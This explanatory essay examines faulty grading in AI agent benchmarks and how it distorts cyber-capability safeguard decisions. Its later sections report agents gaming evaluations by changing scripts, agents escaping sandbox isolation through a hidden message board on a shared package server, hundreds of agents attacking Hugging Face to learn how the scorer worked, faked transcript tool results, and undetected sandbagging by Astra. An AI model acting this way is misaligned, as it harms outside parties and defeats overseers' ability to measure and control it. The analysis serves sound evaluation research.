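In BIRD, an agent answers English questions by writing queries in the database language SQL. The grader runs the agent's query and the gold (reference) query and passes the agent if the results match. The checklist flagged the right kinds of problem in BIRD, which lost points because nobody had fully verified its gold queries (T.7) or ruled out ambiguous questions (T.8). Zhu and colleagues then used BIRD as an example of good reporting on a flawed benchmark, but their correction for wrong gold answers is questionable.

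Their model report assumes that a share e = 11.65% of the gold queries are wrong. For an agent with a reported score of s, it estimates the true accuracy as

e + (1 − 2e)s

The top agent scored 74.9%, so its estimate is 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749 = 0.691, or 69.1%. For an agent that scored 0%, the estimate is 11.65%. The same model report gives an agent that does nothing a score of 0%, so its formula implies that an agent that never writes a query is right nearly 12% of the time.

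The formula closely resembles the grading-error formula, s = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p), which calculates the reported score s from the true accuracy p, the false-fail rate m and the false-pass rate f. If m and f both equal e, this becomes s = e + (1 − 2e)p. Zhu and colleagues use the same expression to calculate true accuracy from the reported score. Solving the grading-error formula for p instead gives (s − e)/(1 − 2e), which changes the leader's score from 74.9% to 82.5%. The leader's score therefore goes down by 6 points or up by 8, depending on what e means.

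The paper's version is correct if 11.65% of all passes are undeserved and 11.65% of all fails are too. The other version is correct if the grader fails 11.65% of right answers and passes 11.65% of wrong ones. Neither assumption fits BIRD well. When a gold query is wrong, a correct query will often return a different result and fail, but a wrong query passes only if it returns the same wrong result. If no wrong query passed, f would be zero and the true accuracy would be s/(1 − e). Of the three estimates, only this one gives a do-nothing agent 0%.

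| Reported score | Paper's formula | Solved with m = f = e | Solved with m = e, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.9% (the leader) | 69.1% | 82.5% | 84.8% |
| 65.0% (CHESS) | 61.5% | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| 0% (does nothing) | 11.65% | below zero | 0% |

### Testing the correction

The lab's own later work suggests that 11.65% was far too low. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of 498 distinct items that BIRD's developers selected from their larger development set. An AI reviewer built on o3 checked each gold query by running smaller queries on the database, then wrote a report. Two team members independently checked every item it flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. The team then searched for similar mistakes in other items on the same databases and added errors that a team at Arcwise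 had reported earlier. They found at least one fault in 263 items (52.8%). The most common, in 152 items, was a gold query based on a misunderstanding of the data or the structure of the database.

Zhu and colleagues also took their 11.65% from Arcwise, but Jin and colleagues say Arcwise found faults in 161 of the 498 items, or 32.3%. Since 11.65% is 58 out of 498, the lower figure may count only wrong gold queries, not faults in the questions and hints. Neither paper explains the difference.

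If e is 52.8%, the paper's formula ranks the agents backwards, because 1 − 2e is negative. The leader's estimate becomes 48.6%, while T5-3B, an old model that scored 10.4%, gets 52.2%. Solving for p instead gives the leader a negative accuracy. The underlying mistake would be to treat the share of faulty items as the grader's error rate, since a faulty item can still produce a fair verdict. For example, one BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, and its hint wrongly defines this as K-12, which includes kindergarten. The gold query makes the same assumption, so an agent that follows the hint passes.

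Jin and colleagues therefore measured directly how the faults affected scores. They drew 100 items at random from the 1,534 in the development set and corrected the 48 that had faults, changing 41 gold queries and 19 questions, among other things. They then ran 16 open-source agents from BIRD's leaderboard on both versions. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected items and four scored lower, with changes from −4 to +19 points. On average, an agent gained credit for 16.4 items and lost it for 8.0, so the paper's formula had moved most scores in the wrong direction.

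Some agents rose or fell by as many as nine places. Contextual-SQL dropped from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. The choice of sample doesn't seem to explain these changes, because the ranking on the original 100 items was close to the ranking on the full development set (a correlation of 0.85). The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected items was only 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 agents.

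CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The model report had estimated its true accuracy at between 59.1% and 63.9%. A score on 100 items has a margin of about 8 points either way, but even the low end of about 73% is far above that interval. Of the estimates in the table, only 73.6% falls within the margin, and barely.

Better grading doesn't explain all of the gain. On 12 items, CHESS went from fail to pass after the researchers corrected only the gold query. In 11 of those cases its original query already matched the new answer, so the earlier fail was false. On another 14 items the researchers had also changed the question or the hint, and the clearer question may have been easier. There were also false passes. SFT CodeS-15B, the agent that lost 4 points, had passed two items because it counted duplicates, as the human annotator had mistakenly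 done.

### What other auditors found

BankerToolBench's developers checked their own benchmark against ABC. The pilot study for AGENT4SCI, the testbed presented in *Automating ML for Science*, shows why a written self-assessment is not enough. When agents worked directly in published scientific code, they gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favorable part of the test data or by changing the evaluation script. Once agents could no longer access the test data, AI auditors flagged no runs. The same auditors had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, so this result is reasonably convincing.

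*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two AI models judged all of them, and two groups of people judged 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 fail verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). For OSWorld, 10 of 57 were wrong, even though those runs came from the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. In eight of the ten, the grader had rejected a valid solution. Zhu and colleagues had given OSWorld the checklist's point for accepting every successful end state (O.g.1) because OSWorld's paper described checking for this.

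Of 23 attempts that WebArena marked as failed, 5 should have passed. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts it was asked to find. The lab's own experiments on WebArena had measured only how much the benchmark's faults raised scores. A sample of 23 is small, but at that rate an agent with a reported score of 40% should have scored about 13 points higher, before subtracting any attempts that were wrongly passed. The study can't estimate how many were wrongly passed, because it looked only at attempts marked as failed.

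Checklist marks apply to a whole benchmark, but many faults are in single tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, an automated auditor that checks each task. It gives a language model the task's instruction, gold solution, grader and environment together and has it look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped to validate, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors then confirmed. One task requires a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but its grader searches for their ordinary names. Either part looks fine on its own, so a reviewer who checks them separately could easily miss the mismatch.

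Tu and colleagues also tried BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already reviewed. Five models together found 20 of the 24 faults that the experts had corrected, while the best single model found 13. All five also found a fault that the experts had not flagged, a gold solution that silently dropped two samples. The audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and people still have to decide which are real.

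In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested graders by giving them deliberately wrong attempts. For 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, they removed a step from the reference solution or slightly changed a value, which should make the attempt fail. They also made versions with harmless lookups added, which should still pass. The graders accepted all the harmless versions, but on 33 tasks they also accepted at least one wrong attempt while correctly rejecting an agent that did nothing. A developer who ran only the do-nothing agent would have found no problem with those tasks.

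On another 23 tasks, doing nothing still earned full marks. Zhang and colleagues cite Sierra's March 2026 release as well as the original τ²-bench paper, so the old τ-bench fault apparently remains after the repairs. The attempts in this test were artificial, however, so the results don't show how often real agents make the mistakes that the graders miss.

The checklist barely covers the simulated tools that agents use. Its tool checks concern versions, outages and error handling, and none tests whether a tool's behavior matches its description. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, a tool reports a successful update to the agent when no record has changed, and the grader accepts that message as evidence. The designers disclosed this simplification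 in their paper, but not to the agent. In τ²-bench, a tool that adds mobile data should refuse if the phone line is suspended, but that check is switched off. On test cases that Bellibatlu and colleagues built around this defect, the grader passed the faulty tool and failed a repaired one. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, so it may not have affected any published score.

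## What do faulty scores mean for judging dangerous capabilities?

A faulty score on τ-bench might lead a company to buy the wrong customer-service agent. The consequences are more serious when an AI developer uses benchmarks to judge whether a model could help people attack computer systems, because that judgment determines which safeguards the model gets.

### From scores to safeguards

OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that defines High and Critical levels of capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. No benchmark tests either definition directly, so OpenAI has to infer a model's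 level from narrower tests.

When the lab wrote its checklist, developers were already reporting agent benchmark results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. Zhu and colleagues list RE-Bench under OpenAI's card for GPT-4o and MLE-bench under the card for o1. Both benchmarks test machine-learning engineering, a skill relevant to whether AI could speed up AI research.

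Cybersecurity scores then rose quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The exercise is a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. It judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of that level. By March 2026, however, it was applying safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

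OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) lists the three tests behind the company's decision on the model's cyber capability: capture-the-flag puzzles, a simulated network called Cyber Range, and the Kang lab's own CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks because it had trouble adapting the rest to its systems. The model received neither a description of the vulnerability nor the application's source code, and it scored between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability because its cyber results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also added automated monitoring and other protections.

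The card specifies version 1.0 of CVE-Bench. In version 2.0, the lab had repaired two graders that accepted failed attacks, but the card does not mention these faults. They probably didn't change the decision, since they would have inflated the scores of both models being compared. They would have mattered more if OpenAI had relied on the score alone to judge how many real websites the model could break into.

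xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also reports CVE-Bench, with a score of 39.8%, up from 35.2% for Grok 4.5. It doesn't specify the version. The gain of 4.6 points is worth less than two of the benchmark's 40 tasks, and xAI sensibly makes little of it. The card also lists an internal version of KernelBench among its tests of how much the model can help with research and development.

GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in September 2026. The evidence included more than percentage scores. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary account to full control. Experts can check a demonstration like that without trusting a benchmark's grader, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a model lacks the capability.

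### Missing a dangerous model

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 45% on a hacking benchmark. One model truly succeeds on 40% of attempts, but the grader passes 10% of its failed attempts, so it scores 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 46%. Another truly succeeds on 60%, but the grader rejects 28% of those successes, so it scores 0.72 × 0.60 = 43%. The developer adds safeguards to the weaker model and releases the stronger one without them.

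The numbers are invented, and the ranking reverses only because the grader's error rates differ between the two models. If the grader made both kinds of error at those rates for both models, the weaker one would score 35% and the stronger one 47%, and the developer would get both decisions right. Under the grading-error formula given earlier, error rates that are the same for both models can't reverse their ranking unless the rates for the two kinds of error add up to more than 100%. In practice, error rates do differ from model to model.

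False alarms have real drawbacks. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of early evidence that Astra might be Critical, Campus Technology reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the computing power needed to monitor the released model as significant. But an unprotected model that can carry out serious cyberattacks could do far more damage. If missing such a model is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 20. On that reasoning, a developer should act well before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI did so with Astra, tightening security when its early tests could not rule out the Critical level.

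Of the six faults with measured effects in Zhu and colleagues' main findings, five overstate agents' ability and one, OSWorld's broken tasks, understates it. This emphasis is slightly awkward for safety work, where understating ability is usually the more dangerous mistake. It probably reflects what was easy to measure. An agent that does nothing can show that a grader is too lenient, but showing that a grader is too strict requires a correct solution that it rejects.

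Understated scores also matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader passes 10% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. If a model actually succeeds on 10% of attempts, false passes add 9 points and false fails remove 1, so it scores 18%. If it succeeds on 90%, false passes add 1 point and false fails remove 9, so it scores 82%.

Repeated attempts also change how much each kind of scoring error matters. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. If each failed trial had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly scored as a pass, a model that always failed would still pass about 15% of scenarios. Occasional false fails would do little harm, because the model needs only one success. But if a scenario is broken so that no trial can pass, running more trials doesn't help.

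### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation later that year, after an audit found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can end up "misrepresenting safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI relies partly on coding scores to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework.

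The audit covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they looked at the automated analysis, and identified 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the real number could be higher.

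Some tests required details that the instructions left out, as in SWE-bench Verified. Some instructions were misleading. Other tests were too weak to catch incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

Models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed many of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions may explain others. Adding 30 points to a model's score to correct for broken tasks would therefore be wrong. A developer needs to know whether each fault raises or lowers the score, especially if the result is close to a safety threshold.

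### Agents that attack the test

Kang argued in a November 2025 talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, that benchmark quality is becoming more important because agents are very good at gaming benchmarks and because the results are starting to affect policy. He pointed out that people had cited KernelBench as evidence about whether AI can do AI research on its own. If an agent raises its score by exploiting KernelBench's grader, a policymaker could mistake the higher score for faster progress toward automated research.

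Four people at the UK government's AI Security Institute helped write the checklist, which drew partly on Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. It also drew on evaluation guidance from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and on an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In an earlier talk on *CVE-Bench*, Kang (2025) mentioned sharing that benchmark with the UK and US government institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic.

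In July 2026, some agents went much further than gaming a grader and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among tens of thousands that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack came about.

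The agents ran in separate sandboxes and were supposed to be isolated from one another. But they all installed software through the same package server, where they could see traces of other agents' activity. One agent started leaving messages in the names of folders it created there. Eventually about 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the ExploitGym paper had led the agents to expect such a check, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face cut off their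 access on 13 July.

Much of this began when agents got stuck on impossible tasks and searched widely for ways to cheat. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into with the specified vulnerability. ABC includes a check that every task is solvable (T.8). Failing that check makes scores less accurate, and here it also gave capable agents a reason to attack the test.

Those impossible tasks make ExploitGym scores hard to interpret too. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. If 30% to 40% of the tasks in that test were impossible and every pass was genuine, Astra solved about 61% to 71% of the possible ones.

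ABC's isolation checks would have caught part of the problem. T.5 requires developers to keep agents away from the answers, and a flag that an agent can calculate from public information fails that check. T.4 requires developers to clear leftover data between runs, but this does little to separate agents running at the same time. OpenAI switched to a fresh package server on 6 July, after an earlier group of agents had misused the old one. The switch erased the earlier messages, but a new message board was running two days later.

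No item on the checklist explicitly requires developers to keep simultaneous agents apart or to stop them from attacking outside systems. Item T.6 rules out live websites, but it does so to keep the test from changing. The checks are still useful, but they aren't enough for agents that can find a hidden channel and organize hundreds of other agents through it.

The incident also weakens a common remedy for bad graders, which is to read the transcript as well as check the result. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked tool results. Those were small experiments, and METR found no sign that agents had used them to hide a larger operation. Even so, evaluations that rely on transcripts now need to stop the agents being tested from altering them. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run.

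### What a valid score leaves open

Even a benchmark with perfect graders and no impossible tasks could be a poor measure of danger, for instance if its tasks don't resemble real threats. ABC covers this only in a reporting check (R.5), which developers can pass with a clear explanation even if the tasks are unrepresentative.

Kang pointed out that earlier work had found AI could exploit about 60% of a set of real vulnerabilities, but that set wasn't chosen to represent vulnerabilities in general. For CVE-Bench, the lab took critical vulnerabilities in open-source software from a particular period in the US government's database. GPT-4o exploited about 10% of them when given no description and 15% when given one. Differences between the agents could explain some of the gap, but the choice of tasks can matter as much as any grading fault.

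CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI notes that flaws in operating systems can matter more for large attacks. OpenAI also notes that its Cyber Range has no active defenders who might notice and stop the model. It considers excellent results on all three of its cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. That rule guards against a single inflated score, but one badly understated score could keep a dangerous model below the threshold.

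A valid score also doesn't show that the developer tested the model at full strength. Better prompts, extra training or more time might reveal abilities that the test missed, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. It tested GPT-5.5 Instant with more reasoning effort than users would get. Developers may also switch off protections that would hide what a model can do, which makes the test riskier. The models that attacked Hugging Face had been set to refuse fewer cyber requests for the evaluation, and OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

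Finally, a model might deliberately do badly because it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. In adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could sandbag without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. But ABC has no check for sandbagging. Its definition of task validity concerns whether an agent can succeed, so a model that could do the task but deliberately failed would get a low score even on a benchmark that met all 43 checks.
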